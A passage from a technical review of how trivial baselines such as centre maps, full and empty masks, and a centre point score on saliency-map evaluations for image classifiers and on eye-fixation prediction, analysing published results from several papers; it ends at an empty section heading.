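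*Explaining AI-Image Detection* includes both controls. In one test with 368 reference masks, a centre map had a pixel average precision of 0.491 and a random map had 0.175. Most of the centre map's score comes from the position of the marked regions. An edge detector, which depends on the image but not on the model, scored 0.389.

A centre control can also do worse than chance. Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026), in *READ*, tested saliency methods for video on COIN, a dataset that records when each step of a procedure, such as opening a bottle, begins and ends. A random map's highest-ranked frame fell within the annotated step in 44% to 52% of the clips, depending on the size of the network. The centre control's did so in only 7.3%. The steps fill about half of each clip on average, so they must usually lie towards the beginning or the end. Their own method reached 53% to 59%, far above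 the centre control but only modestly above the random map.

### What trained methods add

An average lead of 9 to 13 points is still substantial. A method can beat the centre Gaussian only by adapting to the image or by using a better fixed position, and a better fixed position would gain little where objects cluster around the middle. CAM must therefore be getting some information about the object's location from the classifier.

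It is less clear whether that information is useful without any boxes. Choe and colleagues argued in the conference paper that CAM is worth using only in this situation, since it still beats the centre Gaussian, but their own results on CUB do not support this. On that dataset, 66% of the models with random settings scored below the centre Gaussian. In the extended version, CAM with random settings scores 45.0%, compared with 54.4% for the centre Gaussian. This is a harsh test, since the random learning rates ranged from values too small to train the network to values that made training fail, and a sensible researcher would avoid both extremes.

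*A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024) includes a test in which class labels alone determine which model to keep. In this test, CAM with ResNet-50 scored between 29% and 33% on CUB and about 46% on ImageNet, below the centre Gaussian's 2020 scores on both datasets. Choosing the model with true bounding boxes raised CAM's scores to about 70% and 64%. Boxes generated by other models could work almost as well, so researchers may not need to draw any by hand.

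### Current methods

Later methods have outperformed the centre Gaussian by a much wider margin. *F-CAM* adds a trained decoder that turns a coarse map into a detailed one, and its best averages were 89.7% on CUB and 70.6 on OpenImages. The paper's comparison table still includes the centre Gaussian.

In *TriLite*, Sabaghi and Oramas do not include the centre Gaussian in their tables, but they report results on the same three datasets. Their method scored 77.9% on ImageNet and 98.5% on CUB in box accuracy with the class known, and 73.3 PxAP on OpenImages. These scores are about 25, 39 and 28 points above the centre Gaussian's from 2020. The tables also list CAM with VGG at 55.1% on CUB, which is 16 points lower than in Choe and colleagues' re-test and below the centre Gaussian. Comparisons with that row make 2026 methods seem to have improved on CAM by more than they have.

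The protocol is still in use. *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance* (2026), for example, evaluates on CUB with Choe and colleagues' code and MaxBoxAccV2. OpenImages is now used less often, and Sabaghi and Oramas say that many recent methods have no reported results on it.

*TriLite* finds objects very well, but its maps do not explain its classifier. It starts from a frozen network that learned general visual features from 142 million unlabelled images. One small branch predicts the class, and a separate branch divides the image into foreground, background and ambiguous regions. The resulting map is not specific to any class, and the classifying branch does not use it.

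## Keep everything, keep nothing and keep the centre under five scores

Phang and colleagues scored the three trivial masks in the same table as 26 trained maskers, which are networks that generate a mask for an image. The mask that keeps the central half of the image beat all 26 on the saliency metric (SM). Keeping the whole image beat 16 of them on F1, which measures overlap with annotated boxes. Keeping the whole image tied with keeping nothing on pixel average precision (PxAP).

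### The maskers and the table

The study set out to find which ingredients of earlier mask-drawing methods actually improve the maps. Each masker reads the internal activations of a ResNet-50 classifier, from up to five layers, and receives no class label. Phang and colleagues tried three training objectives, alone and in pairs:

- keep the probability of the right class high on the masked-in image;
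- push the probability of the right class down on the masked-out image;
- spread the predictions on the masked-out image as evenly as possible over all classes (maximum entropy).

Phang and colleagues also compared maskers trained against one fixed classifier with maskers trained against a classifier that keeps learning. The second approach comes from *Classifier-agnostic saliency map extraction*, which illustrates it with images made of two identical halves. One classifier could use only the left half and another only the right, with the same accuracy, and a masker trained against the first would mark only the left. Zolna and colleagues therefore keep training the classifier on masked-out images, so that it learns to use whatever evidence remains, and train the masker against a pool of the classifier's past versions. The mask should then cover everything that any classifier could use. Phang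 and colleagues warn that such a mask may explain a particular classifier poorly.

For most of these comparisons they set aside 50,000 images from the ImageNet training set, 50 per class, all with annotated boxes. PxAP needs object outlines, so they computed it on OpenImages. The table below shows the trivial masks and four of the trained maskers. OM is the official metric of the ImageNet localisation contest, an error rate that also counts an image as wrong if the classifier predicts the wrong class. Lower scores are better for OM, localisation error (LE) and SM, and higher scores are better for F1 and PxAP.

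| Mask | Average value | OM | LE | F1 | SM | PxAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 100% | 50.9 | 50.9 | 59.8 | 0.44 | 27.2 |
| Keep nothing | 0% | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 4.72 | 27.2 |
| Centre half | 49.8% | 68.1 | 68.1 | 56.1 | −0.09 | 36.7 |
| Masker with the lowest LE (retrained classifier) | 46.4% | 45.0 | 33.2 | 63.1 | 0.11 | 61.2 |
| Masker with the best SM (fixed classifier) | 32.7% | 49.9 | 39.6 | 52.2 | −0.03 | 55.4 |
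| First layer only, fixed classifier | 84.0% | 57.3 | 48.2 | 57.6 | 0.40 | 34.9 |
| First layer only, retrained classifier | 0.8% | 77.5 | 71.9 | 1.3 | 0.49 | 27.2 |

Phang and colleagues do not discuss the three trivial rows. They go through the trained maskers block by block and, according to the caption, exclude baselines when marking the best results. The rows would have been useful in at least one place, where they describe both masked-out objectives as performing extremely poorly with a fixed classifier. Those objectives had LEs of 39.7 and 41.2, about the same as the 39.8 for the masked-in objective and roughly 10 points better than keeping everything.

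### Why the centre half wins on SM

The SM scores of the trivial masks split into a size term and a classification term, as the 2017 scores do. The table below gives both terms, calculated from the published figures.

| Mask | Size term | Classification term | SM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 0 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Centre half | −0.70 | 0.61 | −0.09 |
| Keep nothing | −3.00 | 7.72 | 4.72 |

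Cropping to the centre half removed evidence that the classifier needed. The geometric mean probability of the right class fell from about 64% to 54%, which added 0.17 to the score. SM still improved, because the size discount of 0.70 was about four times as large. In the 2017 results, one could argue that the crop was harmless, because GoogLeNet classified the centre box slightly better than the full image.

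The best trained masker reached −0.03. Its crops would have covered about 63% of the image on average (again a geometric mean) if they left the class probability at the full-image level, or about 53% if they lowered it as much as the centre half did. Its masks averaged only 32.7% of the image, but SM uses the tightest rectangle around the largest connected patch, and that rectangle can be much bigger than the patch. The centre half may have won only because its rectangle was smaller.

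The comparison is somewhat unfair to the maskers, because Phang and colleagues used LE to choose between them. Maskers chosen for a low SM would probably have produced smaller crops and might have scored better than the centre half.

In a separate comparison with published methods, their final maskers had worse SM scores than two older methods. They suggest this may be because the older methods received the correct class and theirs did not. The missing label may well have contributed, since a masker without one can mark the wrong object. But it is probably not the whole explanation, because the centre half receives no label either, and on the 50,000 held-out images it beat every masker they trained.

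The comparison with published methods used the official validation images, for which the table has no rows for trivial masks. Scores on these images should not be compared directly with scores on the held-out training images. For a fixed classifier, the final masker had an SM of 0.59 on the validation images, while the same design had scored 0.04 on the held-out training images. For the retrained classifier, SM was 0.52 on the validation images and 0.11 on the held-out ones. LE was only 3.6 points higher on the validation images for the fixed classifier and 2.6 points higher for the retrained one.

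A likely reason is that the classifier had already been trained on the 50,000 images. Zolna and colleagues started from a ResNet-50 trained on the ImageNet training set, and the code for the 2020 study, *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability*, is a modified copy of theirs. If Phang and colleagues started from the same network, the images were held out from the masker's training but not from the classifier's. The full-image score, which is the classifier's average loss on whole images, fits this explanation. It was 0.44, lower than the 1.029 that the ResNet used by Chang and colleagues had on the validation images.

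### What the empty mask scores on SM

Keeping nothing has by far the worst SM in the table, as it should, but only because of the 5% floor on the area. Without the floor, an area of zero would make the size term minus infinity, and the empty mask would get the best possible score.

The floor limits the size term to −3.00, which leaves a classification term of 7.72. With 1000 equally common classes, a classifier that returns the same probabilities for every blank input scores 6.91 on average if those probabilities are even, and worse if they are uneven. The extra 0.81 therefore suggests that the network favours some classes when given an empty image, which fits Picard and colleagues' finding that classifiers often make confident predictions on pure fill.

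### Why two opposite masks get the same PxAP

A constant map's PxAP exactly equals the share of pixels that belong to objects, and a random map's is about the same. Every threshold on a constant map keeps either all of the pixels or none, so recall rises from 0 to 1 in one step, and the precision at that step is the object share. This is true whether the constant is 1 or 0. The two rows therefore show that objects cover 27.2% of the scored OpenImages pixels.

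This figure helps to interpret the results of Choe and colleagues, whose tables had no constant or random map. Their centre Gaussian scored 45.8 on OpenImages. A constant map would score 27.2 because of the size of the objects, and the Gaussian's other 18.6 points come from their position. CAM scored 59.1, which is 31.9 points above a constant map, so the Gaussian makes more than half of that gain without using the image.

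The centre half scored only 36.7, partly because it has just two levels. If R is the share of object pixels inside it and P is the share of its own pixels that belong to objects, then

PxAP = P × R + 0.272 × (1 − R).

The mask covers about half of the pixels, so P is about 0.272 × R / 0.5. A PxAP of 0.367 then gives R ≈ 0.74 and P ≈ 0.40. About 40% of the pixels in the central half therefore belong to objects, compared with about 14% outside it. A Gaussian also ranks the pixels within the central half, which raises its PxAP if objects are most common in the very middle.

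The choice of centre control affects how many trained maskers seem to fail. Of the 26, two have a lower PxAP than the centre half and five have a lower PxAP than the centre Gaussian.

### Why keeping everything gets a high F1

Zolna and colleagues define F1 using the mask values directly. Precision is the share of the mask's total value that lies inside the annotated box. Recall is the total mask value inside the box divided by the number of pixels in the box. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). An image with several boxes gets the highest F1 among them.

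Keeping everything has a recall of 1, and its precision is the box's share of the image, b. Its F1 is therefore 2b / (1 + b):

| Box's share of the image | F1 of keeping everything |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.18 |
| 25% | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0.67 |
| 80% | 0.89 |

The average F1 in the study, 0.598, corresponds to a box that covers about 43% of the image. The score is high because ImageNet objects are large.

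Small masks get a low F1 even when they are in the right place. The masker trained only to keep the right class recognisable to a fixed classifier had an average mask value of 11.2% and an F1 of 21.7. Keeping everything had an F1 of 59.8, although its LE was 11 points worse. If a mask of 11.2% lies entirely inside a box that covers 43% of the image, its precision is 1, but its recall is 0.26 and its F1 is 0.41. A masker that correctly marks a bird's head as sufficient evidence therefore gets a low F1.

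Keeping everything beat 12 of the 13 maskers trained with a fixed classifier but only 4 of the 13 trained with a retrained one. This is partly because a retrained classifier makes the masker look for all of the evidence, so the mask tends to cover more of the object, which raises F1. But finding all of the evidence is a different task from explaining one classifier's decision.

### The official metric

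OM should be at least as high as LE, because it adds classification mistakes to localisation mistakes. For the 26 trained maskers, OM is about 6 to 12 points higher. For the three trivial masks, the two scores are identical, so their OM apparently leaves out the classifier's mistakes.

This makes keeping everything look better than it should. Its OM of 50.9 seems to beat several trained maskers, including one with an OM of 54.9 and an LE of only 45.1. In the better rows of the table, the classifier named the right class for about 82% of the correctly located objects. At that rate, the full-image box would have an OM of about 60.

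### The reversed order of the localisation errors

In Dabkowski and Gal's 2017 results, the centre box had an LE of 46.3 and the full image 59.7. Here the order is reversed, with the full image at 50.9 and the centre half at 68.1, almost 22 points higher than the centre box in 2017. No published explanation settles why, but judging by the sources, some causes are more likely than others.

The rule for drawing boxes is an unlikely cause. The 2017 and 2020 rules can give very different boxes for a real saliency map, but they return the same rectangle when the mask is a solid rectangle of ones on a background of zeros. Both return the whole frame for the keep-everything mask.

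An unusual mask shape also seems unlikely. Zolna and colleagues' code produces 224 by 224 pixel masks. A centred square with half that area would be 158 pixels wide after rounding down and cover 49.75% of the frame, matching the 49.8% in the table. A horizontal band with half the area would be 112 pixels high and cover exactly 50%. A disc could also average 49.8%, but its tightest bounding box would cover about 63% of the frame. That box would match most large objects and probably have had a lower error than the full image.

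The choice of images probably explains part of the difference for the full image. An annotated box covered more than half the frame in 40.3% of the validation images in 2017 and 49.1% of the images here. According to the code page, *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability*, annotated boxes exist for only part of the training set. The 50,000 images may therefore not be typical of ImageNet.

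The centre half's result is much harder to explain in this way. The final maskers' LEs were about 3 points higher on the validation images than on the held-out training images, so the training images seem slightly easier, if anything. A box can cover more than half of the frame and still fail to match the centre square. One that fills the entire frame has an IoU of 0.4975 with the square and just misses, and a wide object along the bottom edge can also fail. But for the images alone to produce the reversal, such boxes would have to be very common, occurring in at least 17.2% of the images.

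Cropping before the evaluation could account for both changes. Zolna and colleagues describe two ways to fit a photograph into a 224 by 224 frame. One stretches the whole photograph, and the other scales its shorter side to 224 pixels and keeps the central square. They used the second method for their main results, and noted that it can make an object impossible to locate correctly if more than half of its box lies outside the square.

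The central square of a 4:3 photograph covers 75% of the picture. The "keep everything" box would then be that square, and the centre half would cover only 37% of the original photograph. The table shows which objects each box could match if they shared its centre and proportions.

| Box | Share of the photograph | Objects it can match |
|---|---|---|
| Full image, no cropping | 100% | over 50% |
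| Centre half, no cropping | 50% | 25% to 100% |
| Full image after cropping | 75% | over 37.5% |
| Centre half after cropping | 37% | 19% to 75% |

Cropping lets the full-image box match more objects and makes the centre half miss the largest ones, so both errors would move in the observed direction. Cropping might also explain why the centre half hurt classification here but not in 2017, because the classifier would receive a smaller part of the photograph.

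This is a guess. Phang and colleagues do not specify how they resized the images, and when Zolna and colleagues switched between the two methods, the LE of their masker changed by only 0.6 points. The effect on the trivial masks could be larger, however, because a fixed square cannot adjust to the frame as a trained masker can. The simplest test would be to score the same two boxes on the same images with and without the crop.

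### Recognising failed maskers

The trivial rows are most useful for spotting maskers that have learned almost nothing. The clearest cases come from an experiment in which Phang and colleagues gave the masker input from only one layer of the classifier. Early layers mostly respond to simple patterns such as edges and colours, so a masker limited to one of them has little information about where the object is.

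With a fixed classifier and only the first layer, the masker kept 84% of the image on average. Its LE (48.2), F1 (57.6) and SM (0.40) were close to the scores for keeping everything (50.9, 59.8 and 0.44). Without the keep-everything row, an F1 of 57.6 would look respectable, since it is higher than the F1 of the masker with the best SM. The masker's PxAP of 34.9 is above the 27.2 of a constant map, so it had learned a little about position, but it still scored below the mask that keeps the centre half.

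With a retrained classifier, the average mask value fell to 0.8% when the masker used only the first layer, and the same happened with only the second. The failure is clear from PxAP, which was 27.24 and 27.25 for the two maskers, almost exactly the score of a constant map, and from F1, which was 1.3 for both.

The other scores make it much less obvious. The first of these maskers had an SM of 0.49, close to the 0.44 for keeping everything and far from the 4.72 for keeping nothing. Its LE was 71.9 instead of 100. The masks must have been very faint over large areas, because a few isolated bright pixels would have produced tiny boxes. Thresholding a faint mask at its own average can produce a large box, and SM and LE then no longer depend on how faint the mask was.

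As Zolna and colleagues write it, the rule keeps every pixel whose value is at least the average. In an empty mask, every pixel and the average are 0, so the rule would keep the full image, and keeping nothing would have the same LE and SM as keeping everything. Phang and colleagues must have treated the empty mask as a special case to get an LE of 100. The nearly empty masks of the failed maskers were not treated this way.

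These results also confirm that the study calculated F1 from the mask values, although Phang and colleagues describe it as a comparison of predicted and annotated boxes. A masker with an LE of 71.9 locates 28.1% of the objects correctly. If F1 compared boxes, each of those correct boxes would score above 67 out of 100, so the average could not be below 18. The published average is 1.3.

Two maskers that Zolna and colleagues trained against a fixed classifier also did badly, with LEs of 53.5 and 75.9 on the validation images. The 2017 centre box did better than both, with 46.3, and the full image did better than the second. Their paper includes no trivial masks, so readers would have had to find those scores elsewhere. The two maskers' masks often fooled the classifier without hiding the object. Most classifiers failed on the masked-out images, but their accuracy rose sharply once an inpainting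 program filled the holes from the surrounding pixels.

### Why training needs a limit on size

A masker can drift towards a trivial mask because the training objectives do not rule it out, and keeping everything does well on all three. *What You See is What You Classify* (Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues, 2022) states that a mask of 1 everywhere would clearly minimise its classification and entropy terms. A smaller mask can sometimes score higher than the full image, so this claim is slightly too strong, but keeping everything is still an easy solution that requires no knowledge of the image.

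The usual remedy is a penalty on the sum of the mask values, but a weight that is too low or too high produces one of the two constant masks again. Zolna and colleagues therefore apply the penalty only when the classifier's prediction on the masked-out image differs from its prediction on the original, so the mask can grow without penalty until it hides enough to change the prediction. Phang and colleagues use a similar rule with separate penalty weights for the masked-in and masked-out objectives, and found that tuning the two weights separately helped greatly.

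Such rules do not always prevent a collapse, as the 0.8% masks show. Phang and colleagues tuned the penalty weights with all five layers available, then reused them in the one-layer experiments. The weight on the masked-out side was 15 for the retrained classifier and 10 for the fixed one, which may partly explain why one first-layer masker produced almost empty masks and the other almost full ones.

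An empty mask is sometimes the right answer. Dabkowski and Gal's masking model takes an image and a class, and it should mark nothing if the class is absent. When they always supplied the true class during training, the model ignored it and marked the dominant object every time. They then supplied a false class 30% of the time and trained only on the size penalty in those cases. The model could reduce its loss there only by returning an empty mask, so it had to use the class.

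### Fixed areas, budgets and schedules

In *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi object to size penalties for a different reason, which is that class score, mask size and smoothness have no common unit. Weighting these terms differently produces different masks, and there is no clear way to compare the masks. They instead fix a, the share of the image that the mask must keep, and search for the mask of that size with the highest class score.

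To enforce the area, they sort the mask values from lowest to highest and compare them with a list of zeros followed by ones, in which the ones make up a share a. The penalty is the sum of the squared differences. For four pixels and a = 0.5, the target is (0, 0, 1, 1):

| Mask values, sorted | Penalty |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 |
| 0, 0.1, 0.9, 1 | 0.02 |

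The penalty is high for both constant masks and for a uniform grey mask with the right average. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi start from a mask of all ones and give the penalty a very large weight, which they double twice during the search. They repeat the search for six areas between 5% and 80%, and choose the smallest area at which the masked image's class score is at least as high as the full image's.

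A centre mask of the right size passes the area test perfectly. Fixing the area stops a mask from scoring better because of its size, but a mask based on poor information can still look good when the objects are in the middle of the image.

A fixed area can also force a mask to be larger than necessary. In *Disentangling Where and When*, Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli (2026) study masks for video classifiers and prove that a symmetric area penalty pushes the mask's area towards the target as the penalty's weight grows, even when the classifier needs less of the video. Their own penalty applies only to area above a maximum, and with it the masks settled at about a fifth of that maximum on two datasets of kitchen videos.

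The one-sided penalty does not penalize an empty mask, so the rest of the objective has to prevent one. Vasu and colleagues use the negative log of the class probability, whose gradient does not vanish as the probability approaches zero, so a mask that has removed almost everything still gets a strong gradient towards restoring some evidence. Stalder and colleagues penalize both extremes directly by setting a minimum and a maximum area. The penalty is then the minimum share for an empty mask and 1 minus the maximum share for a full one, in addition to a general penalty on size.

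More recent methods try to adapt the size to each image. *Extremal Contours* (2025) automatically adjusts the weight of the area penalty to find the smallest region that preserves the model's internal representation of the image. Trędowicz and colleagues rescale the mask to a target average value, which they learn together with the mask.

Singh and Namboodiri removed the size penalty in *Saliency as a Schedule* (2024). They treat a saliency map as an order for revealing pixels and use it to create 20 masks of increasing area. They search for the order that maximises the sum of the class scores over the sequence, minimises the sum for the masked-out images, or does both. Every sequence runs from an empty mask to a full one, so these two trivial masks contribute the same amount whatever the order. The method can therefore improve its result only by choosing better masks in between.

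Their method was the best of five in 15 of 18 comparisons, and the three exceptions were all on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. A fixed order from the centre outwards would also be a valid schedule, and it would have been a useful control, especially on MNIST, where the digits are in the middle of the image. The published comparison includes only real saliency methods.

Later papers have not adopted the three trivial masks as standard baselines. Stalder and colleagues report four simple baselines as sanity checks, but Vasu and colleagues compare their masks only with two earlier methods and a simplified version of their own. They report that insertion scores favour their competitors' larger masks. Scoring a mask that keeps the entire video would have shown how large that advantage can get.

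## The centre point in the pointing game

The pointing game scores a saliency map only by its highest point, so the size of the area the map marks does not affect the result. Zhang and colleagues introduced it in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, along with a control that always points at the middle of the image. The control scored 69.5% on PASCAL VOC 2007, higher than one of the real methods, and 27.7% on COCO, where the images are more crowded.

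### The rules

The evaluator names a class that is present in the image, such as "dog", computes the saliency map for that class and finds the map's highest point. The point is a hit if it lies on any annotated dog or within 15 pixels of one, and otherwise a miss. The accuracy for each class is the fraction of points that are hits. The final score is the average over classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. The classifier's mistakes are not counted in the score, because the evaluator supplies the class.

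Zhang and colleagues added the margin to be fair to coarse maps such as those of CAM, which were 7 pixels across on the shorter side. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) still uses the same margin for the same reason. The margin matters most for small objects. A square object 20 pixels wide covers 400 pixels, but the region that counts as a hit covers about 2,300.

The centre point isolates the effect of position better than the centre masks do, because its score doesn't improve for covering less of the image. Object size still affects the score, since a point almost anywhere in the image is likely to hit a large object.

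### The scores in 2016

The original comparison used 4,952 VOC images with 20 classes and 40,137 COCO images with 80 classes. The table gives some of the results as percentages. CNN-S is an improved version of AlexNet, an early image classifier. Deconvolution is similar to the gradient map but discards negative signals as they pass back through the network.

| Method | Classifier | VOC, all | VOC, difficult | COCO, all | COCO, difficult |
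|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre point | none | 69.5 | 42.6 | 27.7 | 19.4 |
| LRP | CNN-S | 68.1 | 41.3 | 32.5 | 24.0 |
| Deconvolution | CNN-S | 73.1 | 45.9 | 36.4 | 28.4 |
| Contrastive excitation backprop | CNN-S | 78.7 | 61.7 | 43.0 | 37.0 |
| LRP | GoogLeNet | 72.8 | 50.2 | 40.2 | 32.7 |
| Gradient | GoogLeNet | 79.3 | 61.4 | 42.6 | 36.3 |
| CAM | GoogLeNet | 80.8 | 61.9 | 41.6 | 35.0 |
| Excitation backprop | GoogLeNet | 79.3 | 60.4 | 43.6 | 37.1 |
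| Contrastive excitation backprop | GoogLeNet | 85.1 | 72.3 | 53.8 | 48.3 |

LRP on CNN-S scored 1.4 points below the centre point on VOC but 4.8 points above it on COCO, so its maps contained some information about where the objects were.

The contrastive version of excitation backprop did best with every classifier on COCO and on both difficult subsets. To locate an elephant, for example, it computes one map for "elephant" and one for "not elephant", then subtracts the second from the first to cancel the evidence they share. It tends to mark only an object's most distinctive part. This gave it a high localisation error but does no harm in the pointing game, because the map's highest point is still on the object.

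The centre point scored so much higher on VOC than on COCO partly because of position, but also because Zhang and colleagues used boxes for VOC and outlines for COCO. A point in the gap between a chair's legs is inside the box but may be well outside the outline.

### The difficult subsets

Zhang and colleagues considered the game trivial for images with one large, dominant object, so they also reported scores on a difficult subset. An image is in the subset for a given class if it meets two conditions:

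- all the objects of that class together cover less than a quarter of the image;
- at least one other labelled class is present.

The first condition lowers the centre point's accuracy because a small object is less likely to reach the middle of the frame. The second lowers it because the centre point gives the same answer for every class. If a photograph shows a dog in the middle and a ball in the corner, the centre point hits the dog and misses the ball. It can hit two objects only if both come within 15 pixels of the middle. A map that responds to the class name can hit both wherever they are.

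This limit is severe on COCO, where the comparison needed about 116,000 maps for each method, or an average of 2.9 classes per image. A fixed point that landed on exactly one labelled class in every image would be correct for only about 35% of the image-class pairs. The published scores are averages over classes, so they could differ from this figure, but the limit helps explain why the centre point scored only 27.7%.

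A saliency method has the same handicap if its map barely changes with the class. In one photograph of an elephant and a zebra, the plain excitation backprop map for "elephant" also marked the zebra. With GoogLeNet, the contrastive version scored 5.8 points higher than the plain one on all VOC images and 11.9 points higher on the difficult subset.

### The 2019 re-implementation

In *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi repeated the game with new code, which they released in a library called TorchRay. The centre point scored 69.6% on VOC and 27.8% on COCO, almost the same as in 2016.

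The table below gives the scores on all images. The number in brackets is (score − centre score) / (100 − centre score), the share of the range above the centre point that the method covers. A method that is always right gets 100, and a negative number means the centre point did better. RISE hides random parts of the image and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that leave a high class score. Extremal perturbations are the fixed-area masks that Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi proposed.

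| Method | VOC, VGG16 | VOC, ResNet-50 | COCO, VGG16 | COCO, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre point | 69.6 (0) | 69.6 (0) | 27.8 (0) | 27.8 (0) |
| Deconvolution | 67.5 (−7) | 68.6 (−3) | 30.7 (4) | 30.0 (3) |
| Gradient | 76.3 (22) | 72.3 (9) | 37.7 (14) | 35.0 (10) |
| Guided backprop | 75.9 (21) | 77.2 (25) | 39.1 (16) | 42.1 (20) |
| Excitation backprop | 77.1 (25) | 84.4 (49) | 39.8 (17) | 49.6 (30) |
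| Contrastive excitation backprop | 79.9 (34) | 90.7 (69) | 49.7 (30) | 58.5 (43) |
| RISE | 86.9 (57) | 86.4 (55) | 50.8 (32) | 54.7 (37) |
| Grad-CAM | 86.6 (56) | 90.4 (68) | 54.2 (37) | 57.3 (41) |
| Extremal perturbations | 88.0 (61) | 88.9 (63) | 51.5 (33) | 56.5 (40) |

By the same measure, contrastive excitation backprop with GoogLeNet covered 51% of the VOC range in 2016, and LRP with CNN-S got −5%.

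With ResNet-50, the gradient map scored 72.3% on all VOC images, which is only 9% of the way from the centre point's score to 100%. On the difficult images, it scored 56.8% against the centre point's 42.4%, which is 25% of the way. Grad-CAM's figure hardly changed, at 68% of the way on all images and 69% on the difficult ones. The choice of images therefore matters much more when judging the gradient map, the weaker method.

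Deconvolution scored below the centre point on VOC with both classifiers in 2019, although it had scored 75.5% with VGG16 in 2016. The two tables probably use the name for different methods. Zhang and colleagues used what they called an improved version of deconvolution, and its VGG16 scores (75.5% on all VOC images and 52.8% on the difficult ones) nearly match those of guided backprop in 2019 (75.9% and 53.0%).

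### Maps without a single highest point

The game is not well defined for a map with several equally high points. In a keep-everything or keep-nothing mask, every pixel ties for the maximum. The code that Facebook published in TorchRay takes a point as its input, so users have to decide for themselves how to get one from the map. Their choice determines the score of a constant map:

- a program that returns the first maximum it finds will usually point at the top left corner;
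- a random choice among the tied pixels is right about as often as the objects' share of the image, plus the margin;
- a rule that accepts any tied pixel on the object gives a constant map 100%.

Quantus, a common toolkit for scoring saliency maps, uses the last of these rules, according to *Playing the Network Backward* (2026). That paper measured how much the rule helps methods that give whole patches of the image the same value. LIME's maps for a vision transformer typically had about 1,100 pixels tied for the maximum. LIME scored 89.7% under the Quantus rule but 69.3% when one of the tied pixels was drawn at random, which dropped it from second to twelfth among the 16 entries for that network. Most of the pixel-level maps had a single highest point, so their scores did not change.

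Binary masks have the same problem, which Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi had to solve for their own method. They computed masks of four different sizes for each image, added them up and blurred the sum. The highest point then tends to be deep inside the region that all four masks share. The same blur would turn a centre mask into the centre point, because a blurred square is highest in its middle. Without the blur, the centre mask would score a hit under the Quantus rule whenever any part of the object reached the central half of the image.

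### Agreement with human expectation

Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022) object in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* that the game compares a map with the region people expect a classifier to use, though the classifier may use a different one. They also apply the name "pointing game" to tests based on overlap. If a classifier recognises a baseball bat from the hitter and the glove, as with the husky in the snow, the game counts a faithful map as a miss. Detecting this kind of reliance is one of the main reasons for making saliency maps.

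The 2016 paper contains a possible case, a map for "sink" that focuses on the faucet. Zhang and colleagues list it as a failure and explain that sinks and faucets often appear together. But the map is correct if the classifier recognises sinks by their faucets. Elsewhere they treat a similar result as a discovery. Their map for "father" concentrates on a child, and they take this as a sign that the classifier associates fathers with children.

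Kim and colleagues built a benchmark in which the right answer is known. Each image has a black background with up to three objects at random positions: a letter, a large box and a small box. The label follows a fixed rule, such as "positive only if both boxes are present". They train a network on these images and check on new ones that it has learned the rule, so they know which objects a saliency map should mark.

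When the rule depended on one object, most of the tested methods did reasonably well on average. When it combined several objects, no method met the benchmark's standard of an IoU above 0.5. A centre point would have little advantage on this benchmark because the objects can be anywhere in the image. The benchmark does include a random map and an edge detector as controls.

The objection mainly concerns misses, which may be correct explanations. The centre point's score also casts doubt on the hits, because many of them require no information about the classifier. Drawing the objects' outlines more carefully would not fix either problem.

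### The centre point in recent papers

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) still includes a row for the centre, with the same 27.8% as the 2019 COCO result. Other recent comparisons leave it out, including the test of tie rules in *Playing the Network Backward*.

*HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) reports a centre score in its text that changes how its other results should be interpreted. On ImageNet-S, a set of ImageNet photographs with object annotations, the centre point was right on 97% of the images and a random point on 61%. The random score is roughly the share of the image that the annotated regions cover, so the centre point's extra 36 percentage points come from its position.

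The paper's main table has 130 scores, from 15 methods on up to ten networks. The centre point scores higher than 117 of them and ties with three. Each score is based on 100 images, so a difference of one percentage point comes from a single image. But the paper's own method also stayed below 97% in larger tests with 1,000 images, scoring 93.6% on one network and 95.8% on another.

The pointing game can still detect very poor saliency maps. On the EfficientViT-B2 network, Grad-CAM scored 55%, which is worse than pointing at random. But Nishankar and colleagues acknowledge that the game cannot distinguish between the better methods on these images, and they recommend reporting localisation scores next to a control that does not use the model.

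### Counting the whole map

Later variants score the whole map instead of its highest point. *The Weighting Game* (Raatikainen and Rahtu, 2022) divides the sum of the map's values inside the object's slightly enlarged outline by the map's total. In one photograph, two maps score a hit in the pointing game, but the map for "zebra" has 61.6% of its total on the zebras and the map for "person" has only 14.7% on the people. The pointing game can also be too harsh. A map for "horse" has 64.6% of its total on the horse, but its highest point narrowly misses the animal.

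Their COCO table reports both scores for six methods on four networks but has no row for the centre point. Ten of the 24 pointing scores are below the 27.8% that the centre point scored in a 2019 study. The comparison is loose, because the two studies may have cropped the images and averaged the results differently, but it is a good reason to include the centre point as a control.

Counting the whole map solves the problem of ties but makes the score depend on object size again, since a keep-everything mask scores the fraction of the image that the object covers. A keep-nothing mask has no score, since its total is zero. *DAVE* (2026) uses a similar measure with boxes, called the Energy Pointing Game.

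Nishankar and colleagues subtract the object's share of the image from this kind of score, so that a uniform map gets zero. A centre mask can still benefit from its position. If an object covers a quarter of the frame and lies entirely within the central half, a mask covering that half has half its total on the object and scores 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25. They therefore report a centre Gaussian alongside their whole-map scores, and it beat most of the real methods on average precision.

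## The centre map in the prediction of human eye fixations

In research on eye movements, a saliency map predicts where people look in a picture, not which pixels a classifier relied on. Researchers test these predictions against fixations, the points where a viewer's gaze pauses, which they record with eye trackers. They have long scored a centre map alongside their models, and they have designed metrics to discount what such a map can predict. The centre map still ranks above 12 entries for published models on the main score of the field's standard benchmark.

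### Why people look at the middle

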